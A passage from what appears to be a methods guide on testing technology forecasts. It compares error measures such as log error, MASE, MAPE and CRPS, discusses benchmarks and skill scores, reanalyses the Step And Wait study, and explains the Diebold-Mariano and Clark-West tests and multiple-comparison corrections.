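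Log errors are undefined for zero or negative values. A common fix, which Hewamalage and colleagues include in their definition, is to add 1 to both the actual and the forecast value before taking logarithms. This is a bad idea for technology costs because it makes the error depend on the unit again. If a solar module costs 0.26 dollars a watt and the forecast was 0.52, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, but adding 1 to both values reduces that factor to 1.21. In dollars per kilowatt, the factor after adding 1 is 2.00. Costs are never exactly zero, so the tester can leave out the 1.

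Log errors do not measure financial loss either. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two gets the same score whether the item costs one cent or a million dollars. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that log errors make misses look much smaller on series with exponential trends. This effect is appropriate for someone who wants to know how well a technique predicts the rate of progress, but a finance ministry should also look at the errors in money. Log errors are also a poor choice for scores with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

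### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the size of past changes instead. The *mean absolute scaled error* is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the hold-out data}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

where $T$ is the number of values in the fitting data. The denominator is the average error that a no-change forecast would have made one step ahead within those data. The lamps' yearly changes were 9, 7, 13 and 11 lumens per watt, which average 10, so an MAE of 7.9 gives a MASE of 0.79.

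The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) allows zeros and negative values, and fails only if the fitting data never change. Hyndman and Koehler tested many measures on three ordinary series, including stock returns and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Only MASE gave usable results for all three, because each of the others involved dividing by zero in at least one series. They called MASE the best available measure. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) adds that MASE has statistical properties that the Diebold-Mariano test requires and various other measures lack.

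The common reading of a MASE below 1 as beating a no-change forecast is misleading when the horizon is longer than one step, because the denominator contains only one-step changes. The no-change forecast for the lamps, 80 lumens per watt in all three hidden years, has a MASE of 2.6. In an example from *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a no-change forecast of the Dow Jones share index for the next 42 days has a MAPE of only 1.4% but a MASE of 3.3. To correct this, Hyndman and Koehler suggest comparing each forecast with past changes over the same horizon. The lamps' average changes over one, two and three years were 10, 20 and 30 lumens per watt, which gives scaled errors of 0.11, 0.36 and 0.52.

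Exponential trends cause a worse problem. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every year, and the fitting data are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The average yearly change is 3.75. A no-change forecast for the next year misses the actual value of 32 by 16, so its MASE is 4.3, even though the same method would have missed by half the actual value in every earlier year too. The score also rises with the length of the record, and with eleven years of fitting data it would be 10.0.

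If the tester records falling cost instead of rising performance, the fitting data are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the next value is 0.5. The no-change forecast now has a MASE of 0.13. For solar power, the scale would come almost entirely from the early decades. If the cost had fallen steadily from 256 dollars a watt in 1956 to 0.82 in 2013, the average yearly change would have been about 4.5 dollars. A 2014 forecast that was 4 dollars too high, an error nearly five times the 2013 cost, would have had a MASE below 1.

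Hewamalage and colleagues consider MASE suitable for series with trends, because past changes already reflect the trend. This is true of a linear trend, where the changes stay the same size, but not of an exponential one. *Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) makes a similar point about dividing errors by the average of the fitting data, which works only if the average stays roughly constant. The lamps' MAE is 13.4% of their average in the fitting years, about twice their MAPE, only because the lamps had improved so much by the hidden years.

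Taking logarithms first solves the problem. Every yearly change in the doubling example is then $\ln 2$, and the no-change forecast scores 1.0 for both rising performance and falling cost. But for a technology that improves at a steady rate, dividing a log error by the yearly change in the logarithm gives the error in years of progress, so MASE on logs has the same drawback as errors in years. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 scores 1.2 if the technology improves by 40% a year and 8.3 if it improves by 5%. A tester who wants to know how far off the forecast performance was should use the plain log error.

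### Errors relative to a benchmark

Another approach divides each error by the error of a benchmark forecast for the same date:

$$r_i = \frac{e_i}{e_i^{\,b}}$$

Forecasters also call this a relative error, but it is a different measure from the one in Gneiting's simulation. It is meant to adjust for difficulty by giving a technique credit for a moderate error in a year when every forecast was bound to be poor. Against a no-change forecast, the absolute values of the lamps' relative errors are 0.08, 0.27 and 0.40, which average 0.25.

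The ratio is unstable because the benchmark is sometimes almost exactly right. Records of the best product on sale, like those that Sood and colleagues compiled, can stay flat for years. In a flat year a no-change forecast has no error, so calculating the relative error requires dividing by zero. Hyndman and Koehler note that relative errors have infinite variance and no defined mean, so averaging more of them doesn't make the result more stable.

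Dividing one MAE by the other is safer, since a single lucky benchmark forecast then has little effect on the result. For the lamps this gives 7.9 / 26.3, or 0.30. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* warns against confusing this ratio of averages with the average of the ratios, which was 0.25. However, the ratio of MAEs needs several forecasts for each technology, because with only one it is the same as a relative error.

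The geometric mean is better than the ordinary average for combining ratios from different technologies. Suppose a technique has twice the benchmark's MAE on one technology and half of it on another. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which makes the technique look worse than the benchmark. Dividing the benchmark's MAE by the technique's instead also gives an average of 1.25, which makes the benchmark look worse. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. Hewamalage and colleagues report that Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes also prefer the geometric mean for ratios like these, but note that one near-perfect result can pull it towards zero and hide bad results elsewhere.

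All these ratios depend on how accurate the benchmark forecast is. The lamps' ratio is 0.30 mostly because lamps kept improving, which made "no change" an easy forecast to beat.

### Whether one forecast can serve several measures

The best forecast depends on the error measure. Kolassa therefore argued in a 2020 paper, which Hewamalage and colleagues discuss, that anyone using several measures should ask for a separate forecast for each. Scoring one forecast on all of them makes it hard to separate the forecaster's skill from the choice of target.

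Others think this matters little in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which found that when the sample was large, the same methods came out best under a wide range of measures. It also found that fitting a model with one measure and judging it with another made no significant difference to its accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues regard additional measures as a sanity check.

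When one method is much better than another, it will probably win on almost any error measure. The choice of measure matters more when methods perform similarly, outcomes are skewed and the sample is small, and tests of technology forecasts often have all three features. The tester can report other measures alongside the one announced in advance. If a technique wins on MAPE but loses on log error, the tester should check whether its forecasts tend to be too low.

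### Mean or median, and a test of S-curves

After choosing an error measure, the tester must also decide how to summarise it across many technologies. The mean counts every large error in proportion to its size, whereas the median gives the typical error regardless of how bad the worst ones were.

In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) made three-year forecasts of the number of papers uploaded each month to the research repository arXiv in each of 148 fields. For each field, they made one forecast from the first third of the record (which they called the emerging stage) and one from the first two-thirds (the established stage). They compared a fitted S-curve with an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors.

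Across all 148 fields, the S-curve had a mean MAPE of 985%, against 50% for ARIMA. But its median MAPE was 36%, slightly better than ARIMA's 38%. A minority of very inaccurate forecasts produced almost all of the difference in the means.

They also trained a neural network on most of the fields and compared all three methods on fields withheld from its training. The table gives the MAPEs for those withheld fields.

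| Stage | Summary | S-curve | ARIMA | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Mean | 5,876% | 60% | 43% |
| Emerging | Median | 43% | 52% | 32% |
| Established | Mean | 35% | 50% | 39% |
| Established | Median | 23% | 27% | 25% |

The worst forecasts were for emerging fields that had not yet begun to grow rapidly. An S-curve must contain a phase of rapid growth, and the fitting procedure could match the flat early data slightly better by starting that phase at the very end of the record. The fitted curve then rose steeply, but the real count did not.

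Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer a simple ARIMA model to an S-curve. The mean errors for emerging fields support this, but the S-curve had a lower median error than ARIMA at both stages, and for established fields it had the lowest mean and median errors of all three methods. Their advice makes sense for an automatic system that will run on hundreds of fields without supervision. An analyst who studies one field and would discard an absurd forecast has less reason to follow it. However, the rule for discarding forecasts would then be part of the technique and would need testing too.

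Using MAPE also magnified the problem. A forecast 100 times too high has a percentage error of 9,900%, which is 198 times the error of a forecast 1.5 times too high. With log errors, the larger miss is penalized only about 11 times as much as the smaller one. Some fields also had only five to fifteen papers a month, so a forecast that was off by a few papers could have a large percentage error.

The neural network's good results on emerging fields call for some caution, because Glavackij and colleagues kept whole fields out of its training data but did not cut off the other fields' records at the forecast origin. The network may therefore have learned from later years how fast uploads to the repository would grow in general, information that was unavailable to ARIMA and the S-curve.

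The test also concerns the number of papers, which measures research activity. A field can produce more papers every year while its technology barely improves, so the results are not direct evidence about S-curves for cost or performance. They still show why a tester should report both the mean and the median error. When the two differ by a factor of 27, as they did for the S-curve over all 148 fields, readers need to see the individual errors.

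Like the median, a count of how often one technique beats another can hide a very large error. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method can come first in such a count by being slightly better on every series but one, even if it is drastically worse on that one.

### Scores for ranges and distributions

A planner may need to know how high a cost could plausibly go, as well as its most likely value. Some forecasts therefore give a range, such as "a 90% chance that the cost will be between 20 and 45 cents a watt", or a full probability distribution.

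The simplest check on a range is its *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and data scientists, explains that two quantiles define a range with a stated coverage. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes could get about 90% coverage by giving nine ranges wide enough to contain almost any outcome and one too narrow to contain almost any.

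The *pinball loss* scores a single quantile. If $q$ is the forecast of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\tau\,(y-q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y) \ \text{ if } y < q$$

For a 90th-percentile forecast, the loss is 9 if the outcome is ten dollars above the forecast and 1 if it is ten dollars below. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected loss until the outcome has only a 10% chance of being higher, which is the definition of the 90th percentile. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

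The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends this to a whole distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual value is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The score equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles, so a distribution does well by being narrow and in the right place. For a forecast that consists of one number, it reduces to the absolute error, which allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of forecast. If costs of 50, 100 and 200 are equally likely, a forecaster who states those probabilities has an expected CRPS of 33. The best single number, 100, has an expected score of 50.

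CRPS is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting explains that forecasters get their best expected score under such a rule by stating what they really believe. Like MAE, CRPS is in the units of the data, so a tester who pools technologies should calculate it on the logarithms of the data.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare techniques over technologies that improve exponentially | Mean absolute log error | All values are positive and have a true zero |
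| See whether forecasts run high or low over many technologies | Mean log error with its sign | Opposite errors have not simply cancelled |
| Explain the size of an error to a general audience | MAPE, or the median symmetric accuracy | With MAPE, the ranking survives a switch from cost to units per dollar |
| Plan a budget | Bias and RMSE in money | One expensive item does not decide the result |
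| Judge forecasts of timing | MAE in years | Nobody has turned calendar dates into percentages |
| Compare series that contain zeros or follow straight trends | MASE | The scaling uses past changes over the same horizon |
| See how much a technique improves on a simple rule | Ratio of MAEs, combined by geometric mean | The simple rule is a serious competitor |
| Describe a typical result when a few errors are enormous | Median, reported with the mean | The enormous errors are visible to the reader |
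| Set a safety margin | Pinball loss at the chosen quantile | Coverage is close to the stated level |
| Judge a full probability forecast | CRPS, on logarithms if pooling technologies | Competing forecasts cover the same dates |
| Compare with old competition results | sMAPE | Both results use the same definition |

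## Comparing with a simple benchmark and telling a real difference from chance

Whether an average error of 20% is good depends on how much the technology changed. Sood and colleagues estimate that incandescent bulbs improved by about 2% a year and wireless data transfer by about 82% a year. Over five years, a forecast of no change would be about 10% too low for bulbs and 95% too low for wireless. An error of 20% would therefore be about twice the no-change error for bulbs, but only about a fifth of it for wireless.

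A benchmark forecast adjusts for this difference in difficulty. It has to be a rule that anyone could have applied at the forecast origin, and accurate enough that beating it is evidence of skill.

### Which benchmarks suit technology data

Two benchmarks cover most cases. *No change* repeats the last value in the fitting data. *Last value plus average growth* starts from the same value and adds the average past change for each year of the horizon. Applied to logarithms, the second is the random walk with drift.

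Whether the growth benchmark or the no-change benchmark is harder to beat depends on how fast the technology improves and how noisy its record is. The growth benchmark has the average squared error given earlier for a random walk with drift, $K^2(h + h^2/m)$, where $K^2$ is the variance of the yearly shocks and $m$ is the number of past changes. A no-change forecast avoids the error from estimating the drift but leaves out the true drift of $\mu$ a year, so its average squared error is $K^2h + \mu^2h^2$.

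The growth benchmark is more accurate if $|\mu|$ is greater than $K/\sqrt{m}$, whatever the forecast horizon. With yearly shocks of about 10% ($K$) and nine past changes ($m$), the threshold is 3.3% a year. Solar power improves by about 10% a year, well above the threshold, so beating "no change" shows very little about the quality of a solar forecast. For a technology that improves by 1% or 2% a year, "no change" may be the harder benchmark to beat. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should run both benchmarks and expect a good technique to beat both.

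The benchmark's growth rate should come from each technology's own fitting data, because applying Moore's law to every technology would give a benchmark that almost any technique could beat. Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months implies growth of 59% a year. Of the 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied, only fibre optics and wireless approached or exceeded that rate.

### Skill scores

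A skill score expresses the improvement over a benchmark as a fraction of the benchmark's error:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the technique}}{\text{error of the benchmark}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as inaccurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The forecast's error and the benchmark's error must be calculated with the same measure and for the same dates.

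The lamp forecasts had an MAE of 7.9 lumens per watt, compared with 26.3 for a forecast of no change, so their skill was 0.70. But the lamps had gained an average of 10 lumens per watt a year in the fitting data. Adding 10 a year to the last value gives forecasts of 90, 100 and 110, with an MAE of 6.3. Against this benchmark, the skill of the original forecasts is −0.25, which shows how much a skill score depends on the benchmark. The negative score does not prove that the technique was bad, because nobody in year 5 could have known that adding a fixed amount each year would do better than adding a fixed percentage.

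The same thing happens with real forecasts. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), a paper introducing software for comparing forecasts, repeats an analysis of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions for the US economy. From 1985 to 2007, the survey's RMSE for output growth four quarters ahead was 26% lower than that of a no-change forecast, but only 2% and 5% lower than those of two autoregressions, which predict growth from its own recent values.

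Published scores often use squared errors, which make the same improvement look larger. If RMSE is 26% lower, the average squared error is 46% lower, so a reported skill score should name both the error measure and the benchmark.

### Simple techniques in forecasting competitions

Makridakis's M-Competitions give the best-known evidence that simple forecasts are hard to beat. In the fourth, M4, competitors forecast 100,000 time series. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries relying purely on machine learning did worse than a benchmark that combined three simple methods. The winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a traditional method that gives recent values more weight.

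Machine learning did better in M5, a competition to forecast retail sales. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones, contrary to four decades of earlier results. But they doubt it will happen again. Even in M5, only 7.5% of teams beat the best simple benchmark.

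M6, the latest competition in the sequence, concerned financial markets. It covered 100 publicly traded assets and scored forecasts live, so nobody could tune a method to known outcomes (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2025, *The M6 forecasting competition*).

None of these competitions was about technology. The M5 entrants had thousands of related sales series to learn from, while a technology forecaster may have 20 yearly values. The results are a good reason to include a simple benchmark in every test, but they can't show whether an S-curve beats an exponential trend for batteries.

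### Nine techniques on 25 technologies

Sood and colleagues ran one of the few large tests of technology performance forecasts that included a no-change forecast. They collected records for 26 technologies in six markets: light sources, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They dropped one technology that had a single observation, which left 25 technologies with 804 yearly values in all.

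The Step And Wait model is designed to imitate records of the best product on sale each year, which typically stay flat for several years and then jump. Its two parts predict how long a technology will go without improving and how large the next improvement will be. Both predictions start from what is typical of all the technologies and move towards the technology's own history as it accumulates improvements. The model predicts an improvement of about 42% every 1.25 years for magnetic storage and about 12% every 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

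The model can also use five covariates, which are additional variables that might affect progress: the year the technology was introduced, its order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, the number of earlier steps and the average earlier wait. In the fitted model, newer technologies improved in larger and more frequent steps, while technologies with more competitors improved in smaller and less frequent ones.

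Step And Wait had eight rivals:

- an exponential trend
- three S-curves: the logistic, the Gompertz and the Bass model, which comes from research on how new products spread
- the Gupta model, originally a model of when shoppers buy coffee and how much
- the Tobit II model, which predicts whether a step will happen and then its size
- a regression that predicts each year's change from the covariates
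- no change.

The test used a single fixed origin for each technology and withheld the last five years of data. To forecast one technology, Sood and colleagues fitted Step And Wait to the earlier years of all the others, then applied it to that technology's earlier years. To give the competing exponential and S-curve models a fair chance, they also fitted those models to all the technologies at once, as their appendix explains. They also made each curve pass through the last fitted value, which generally made the competing models more accurate.

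The table gives the median error over the 25 technologies. The "log error" columns show the average absolute error in the natural logarithm of performance, so 0.24 means forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.27.

| Technique | Log error, no covariates | Percentage error, no covariates | Log error, with covariates | Percentage error, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | **0.20** | **5%** | **0.13** | **7%** |
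| No change | 0.24 | 6% | | |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 7% | 0.31 | 8% |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 8% | 0.31 | **7%** |
| Bass | 0.28 | 8% | 0.56 | 21% |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 9% | 0.32 | **7%** |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 14% | 0.34 | 16% |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 12% | 0.30 | **7%** |
| Regression on changes | | | 0.55 | 13% |

Without covariates, the no-change forecast came second, behind Step And Wait. The exponential trend, all three S-curves and both borrowed step models had larger median errors than no change. The exponential trend had a skill of −0.88 relative to no change, while Step And Wait had a skill of 0.17 without covariates and 0.46 with them.

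Adding covariates raised Step And Wait's percentage error from 5% to 7%, the same as the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models. All four do slightly worse than a forecast of no change.

### Percentages of a logarithm

Looking closely at the percentages mostly resolves the conflict between the two measures. Sood and colleagues define the percentage error as the error divided by actual performance. But they fitted the models to the logarithm of performance relative to the technology's first year, and the published percentages make sense only if they divided the error by that logarithm instead of by performance itself.

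The table lists a median percentage error of 6% for the no-change forecast, which is inconsistent with its median log error of 0.24. That median means at least half the technologies had an average log error of at least 0.24 over the five years. The smallest ordinary percentage error consistent with that average comes from a technology that stays flat for four years and then jumps by 1.2 on the log scale in the fifth. The forecast is then exactly right four times and 70% too low once, for an average error of 14%. The median percentage error therefore can't be below 14%.

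The logarithm of improvement since the first year has no true zero, because its zero point depends on when the record starts. For a technology that has improved 55-fold since its introduction, the logarithm is 4, and a log error of 0.24 is 6% of that. For one that has improved by only 65%, the logarithm is 0.5, and the same error is 48%. Starting a record ten years later would change these percentages even if every forecast stayed the same.

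The rise from 5% to 7% is therefore weak evidence that covariates make the forecasts less accurate. The log errors are a better guide, and Step And Wait has the lowest median log error.

### What five mostly flat years can show

Sood and colleagues also published the error of each model with covariates on each technology, and these figures show where that low median came from. Step And Wait had the lowest error, or tied for it, on ten of the 25 technologies. On five of those ten, its error was 0.00, probably because the technology did not improve during the hidden years and the model predicted no step. A no-change forecast would then also have scored zero on these five, but the table does not include one.

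The median errors of both Step And Wait and the Gupta model were zero in 2005 and 2006, the first two hidden years, because most of the records stayed flat at the start of the test and a flat forecast matched them exactly.

Step And Wait did badly on some technologies whose performance changed a lot. Its average log errors for LED lighting, laser printers and magneto-optical storage correspond to forecasts that are off by a factor of four to five. The exponential trend was closer on all three. A firm choosing which technology to invest in probably cares more about these cases than about a correct forecast that arc lamps will stay the same.

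Averaging the published errors instead of taking the median removes Step And Wait's advantage. The mean log error is 0.41 for both Step And Wait and the logistic, and 0.42 for the exponential. Compared directly with the logistic, Step And Wait was more accurate on ten technologies, less accurate on twelve and level on three.

Step And Wait's median error is sensitive to the result for a single technology. The median is the thirteenth error in order of size, 0.13, and the fourteenth is 0.26. If the error for one of the twelve technologies below the median had been 0.26 or more, the median would have doubled to 0.26, slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast.

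The five-year test window also helps flat forecasts. Step And Wait estimates an average wait of five years or more for twelve of the 25 technologies, so many of them would be expected to take at most one step during the test. Over 20 years, most would take several steps, and a flat forecast would fall far behind.

How flat a record looks also depends on the measure. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW*, a 2013 blog post on the economics of data storage that replied to the study, points out that steps and a smooth exponential barely differ for magnetic disks, which have the shortest waits in the data. It adds that storage costs depend on bytes per dollar, and that a new generation of disks typically starts more expensive per byte than the old one and then gets cheaper. A record of the best density on sale can therefore be flat in a year when the price of storage is falling.

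The study is good evidence that forecasters should seriously consider a forecast of "no change" over five years when they measure performance by the best product on sale, but weak evidence that Step And Wait forecasts better than a logistic curve. Sood and colleagues call Step And Wait "significantly superior" among models without covariates but don't report a significance test.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

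If two techniques are equally good, one of them will still have the lower error in almost any test. Diebold gives the example of two sets of inflation forecasts with average squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The first set wins, but that could be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test works like this:

1. Choose a *loss function* $L$, which turns each error into a penalty, such as the absolute log error or the squared error.
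2. For each forecast date, subtract one technique's loss from the other's: $d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$. A positive difference means that technique 2 did better on that date.
3. Take the average of these differences, $\bar d$.
4. Estimate the standard error of $\bar d$, allowing for correlation between neighbouring dates.
5. Divide $\bar d$ by its standard error. In a large sample, equally accurate techniques give a result beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

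Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, showed that the test works with many kinds of loss function, even when the errors are biased, non-normal and correlated with each other. A tester can also use it without knowing how the forecasts were made, for example to compare an expert panel with a trend line. Diebold objects to splitting a record to choose between models, but still recommends the test for comparing forecasts.

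The test assumes that the loss differences have a constant average and variability throughout the hidden period. Errors in dollars break this assumption when costs fall a thousandfold, so log errors are safer. Diebold recommends plotting the differences and checking them for trends and sudden shifts.

If the differences are independent, the test is essentially a paired t-test, like the one used for the seven fighter jets. The average difference in log error between Step And Wait and the logistic, both with covariates, is 0.004 over the 25 technologies, with a standard error of 0.048. The t-statistic is 0.09, so there is no sign of a real difference in average accuracy. Technologies in the same market probably rise and stall together, which would make the true standard error larger.

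### Why overlapping forecasts exaggerate the evidence

Forecasts from successive origins overlap, so their loss differences tend to be similar. Treating these differences as independent makes the standard error too small.

The original test corrects for this by adding the covariances between differences that are up to $h-1$ dates apart, where $h$ is the horizon:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j, \qquad \text{standard error of } \bar d = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{P}}$$

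$P$ is the number of forecasts, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ dates apart.

The rolling-origin test on 20 yearly values gave six five-year forecasts. If the correlation between two loss differences equals the share of years that their forecasts have in common, the six forecasts contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap would then make the standard error about half as large as it should be.

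The correction needs enough data to estimate the covariances. With six forecasts there are only two pairs that are four dates apart, and the estimated variance can even come out negative. Shin and Schor describe a common adjustment from 1997, which compares the result with a t-distribution after multiplying it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

For ten one-year forecasts, this factor is 0.95. For six five-year forecasts, it is 0.24, which would reduce a seemingly impressive statistic of 4 to 0.94. This large reduction is appropriate because six overlapping forecasts provide almost no evidence.

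Shin and Schor simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts to see how often each version of the test would wrongly find a difference. A test at the 5% level should do so in 5% of runs. With 25 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test wrongly found a difference in about 35% of runs and the 1997 version in about 13%. *Fixed-smoothing* tests, which allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate, came closer to 5%. One of them wrongly found a difference in about 8% of runs, which fell to about 5% with 75 forecasts.

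The choice of test version can change a published conclusion. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. For forecasts of current-quarter growth, three standard versions of the test showed a significant difference, but four fixed-smoothing and related versions did not. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the latter four in short samples.

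### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally good"

A test with few cases often misses a real difference. In another of Shin and Schor's simulations, one forecast was truly better than the other. With 75 one-step forecasts, the tests detected the difference in only 9% to 13% of runs, after a correction that gave them all the same false alarm rate. For forecasts 12 steps ahead, they detected it in 5% to 8% of runs, hardly more often than if the forecasts had been equally good. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the standard and fixed-smoothing versions detected it in 75% to 81% of runs.

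These rates depend on the size of the difference in the simulation, but a tester can make a similar calculation for a real comparison. The standard error for Step And Wait and the logistic was 0.048, so a test on 25 technologies would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap in average log error were about 0.14, a third of Step And Wait's average error. Smaller improvements could be valuable and still go undetected.

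Requiring significance also affects which technique is chosen. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, note that adding a Diebold-Mariano test to a forecasting contest tends to increase support for the simpler model. The effect arises when the tester keeps the simple model unless the test rejects it, which seldom happens in a small sample. Keeping the simple model may be a sensible default if the complex one is expensive to run or hard to explain. If both are equally convenient, a forecaster who must choose today can use the one with the lower error, and save the significance test for deciding whether to tell others that it is better.

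### When one model contains the other

The usual test needs a correction when the simpler model is a special case of the larger one. For example, a random walk with drift becomes a no-change forecast if the drift is zero, and a logistic curve becomes an exponential as its ceiling rises towards infinity.

If the true drift is zero, the larger model still has to estimate it, and the estimate will almost never be exactly zero. With five past changes and a five-year horizon, the formulas above give an average squared error of $5K^2$ for no change and $10K^2$ for the model with drift. Because the larger model has the higher expected error, an ordinary test that takes equal errors as its null hypothesis is biased against it.

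Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's error. If $f_{1t}$ is the smaller model's forecast and $f_{2t}$ the larger one's, the tester calculates

$$(y_t - f_{1t})^2 - \left[(y_t - f_{2t})^2 - (f_{1t}-f_{2t})^2\right]$$

for each date, averages the results and divides by the standard error. A value above 1.645 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the extra parameters help. In the drift example, the gap between the forecasts is the estimated drift times five. Its square averages $5K^2$, exactly the larger model's handicap.

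Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra parameters were useless. A test at the 10% level should have found an improvement in 10% of runs. The unadjusted test typically found one in fewer than 1%, and the adjusted test in about 8%.

A larger model can pass the adjusted test and still forecast worse than the benchmark. Suppose costs really fall by 3% a year, with shocks of 10%, and the drift is estimated from five past changes. A long enough test would detect this drift, but it is below the threshold $K/\sqrt{m}$ of 4.5% a year, so a forecast of no change is still more accurate. The adjusted comparison therefore suits a scientist who wants to know whether the technology has a trend, but a planner who wants the smallest errors should compare the unadjusted errors.

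### Many techniques and one winner

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one comparison chosen in advance. If a tester runs independent tests comparing 20 techniques with a benchmark, and none is truly better or worse, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different. A technique picked because it scored best also tends to look better than it really is, an effect called the winner's curse.

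The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons, the threshold for each test falls from 5% to about 0.6%. This is safe but often too strict, because similar techniques tend to succeed and fail together.

Diebold points to two simulation methods that take the resemblance into account. Halbert White's *reality check* removes each technique's average advantage over the benchmark, then resamples the hidden-period losses many times. It records the largest apparent advantage in each resample and checks how often chance alone produces one as large as the best advantage actually observed. The *model confidence set*, by Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason, discards the techniques that are clearly worse until the data can't distinguish between those that remain. The remaining set should contain the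 best technique with a stated probability, such as 95%. A large set is a sign that the test had little power.

Both methods need the losses of every technique tried, including abandoned versions. The table from Sood and colleagues has 16 combinations of technique and covariates, each with two error measures. They also mention versions without logarithms, curves that did not pass through the last fitted value, and models fitted to each technology separately. They kept whichever choice generally gave better results, and at least some of these comparisons seem to have used the hidden years. This selection mostly helped the rivals, so it doesn't explain Step And Wait's low median. Sood and colleagues had set out to test Step And Wait, so its score is less affected by the winner's curse than if they had picked it from a list of nine afterwards.

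### When to say "better", "no worse" or "cannot tell"

Before the test, the tester should choose the benchmark, the horizon, the main error measure and a *margin*, which is the largest disadvantage that would not matter to the forecast's user. After the test, the tester calculates the technique's average advantage over the benchmark and a 95% interval around it, allowing for overlap and for the number of techniques compared.

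- Say **better** if the whole interval is above zero.
- Say **no worse** if the interval includes zero but excludes any disadvantage larger than the margin.
- Say **cannot tell** if the interval includes both zero and a disadvantage larger than the margin.

If the whole interval is below zero, the technique is worse. The table applies this rule to three comparisons, assuming that the cases are independent and making no correction for multiple comparisons.

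| Comparison | Average advantage | 95% interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFDEA over regression, seven jets, earliest-date rule | 2.7 years | 0.7 to 4.8 | 1 year | Better |
| The same, with the latest-date rule | 2.0 years | −0.9 to 5.0 | 1 year | No worse |
| Step And Wait over logistic, 25 technologies, with covariates | 0.004 in log error | −0.09 to 0.10 | 0.05 | Cannot tell |

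Step And Wait's verdict would change to "no worse" if the margin were 0.10 instead of 0.05, so analysts have to choose the margin before they see the result. The fighter verdict depends on TFDEA's date rule, so an honest report would give both rows.

Finding that one method forecasts no worse than another can be a good or a disappointing result, depending on the methods. If a cheap trend line does no worse than an expensive panel of experts, that is a good reason to use the trend line, but an elaborate model that only matches a simple benchmark, such as the last value plus average growth, gives forecasters a reason to use the benchmark instead.

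## Pooling many technologies: what hindcasts of costs have shown

Even a careful hold-out test on one technology provides little evidence about how well a forecasting technique works. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014, then forecast the number up to 2018. All the withheld values fell inside the study's prediction intervals. But the values came from a few consecutive years of one technology, so they amount to roughly one trial. Intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes but containing only 80% would still pass a single trial four times out of five.

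Twenty independent technologies would make a much harder test. Intervals with 95% coverage would miss at most one of the twenty about 74% of the time, compared with only 7% for intervals with 80% coverage. Cost records often have just 15 or 20 yearly values, so testers can get this many trials only by pooling technologies.

Pooling assumes that the same kind of process generates the costs of every technology, and that technologies differ only in parameters such as how fast costs fall and how much they fluctuate. Nagy and colleagues call this their key postulate. A tester also needs technologies whose unexpected cost changes are mostly independent of one another, and a pool that resembles the technology the forecaster cares about.

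### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years without gaps. They tested six formulas that predict the logarithm of unit cost.

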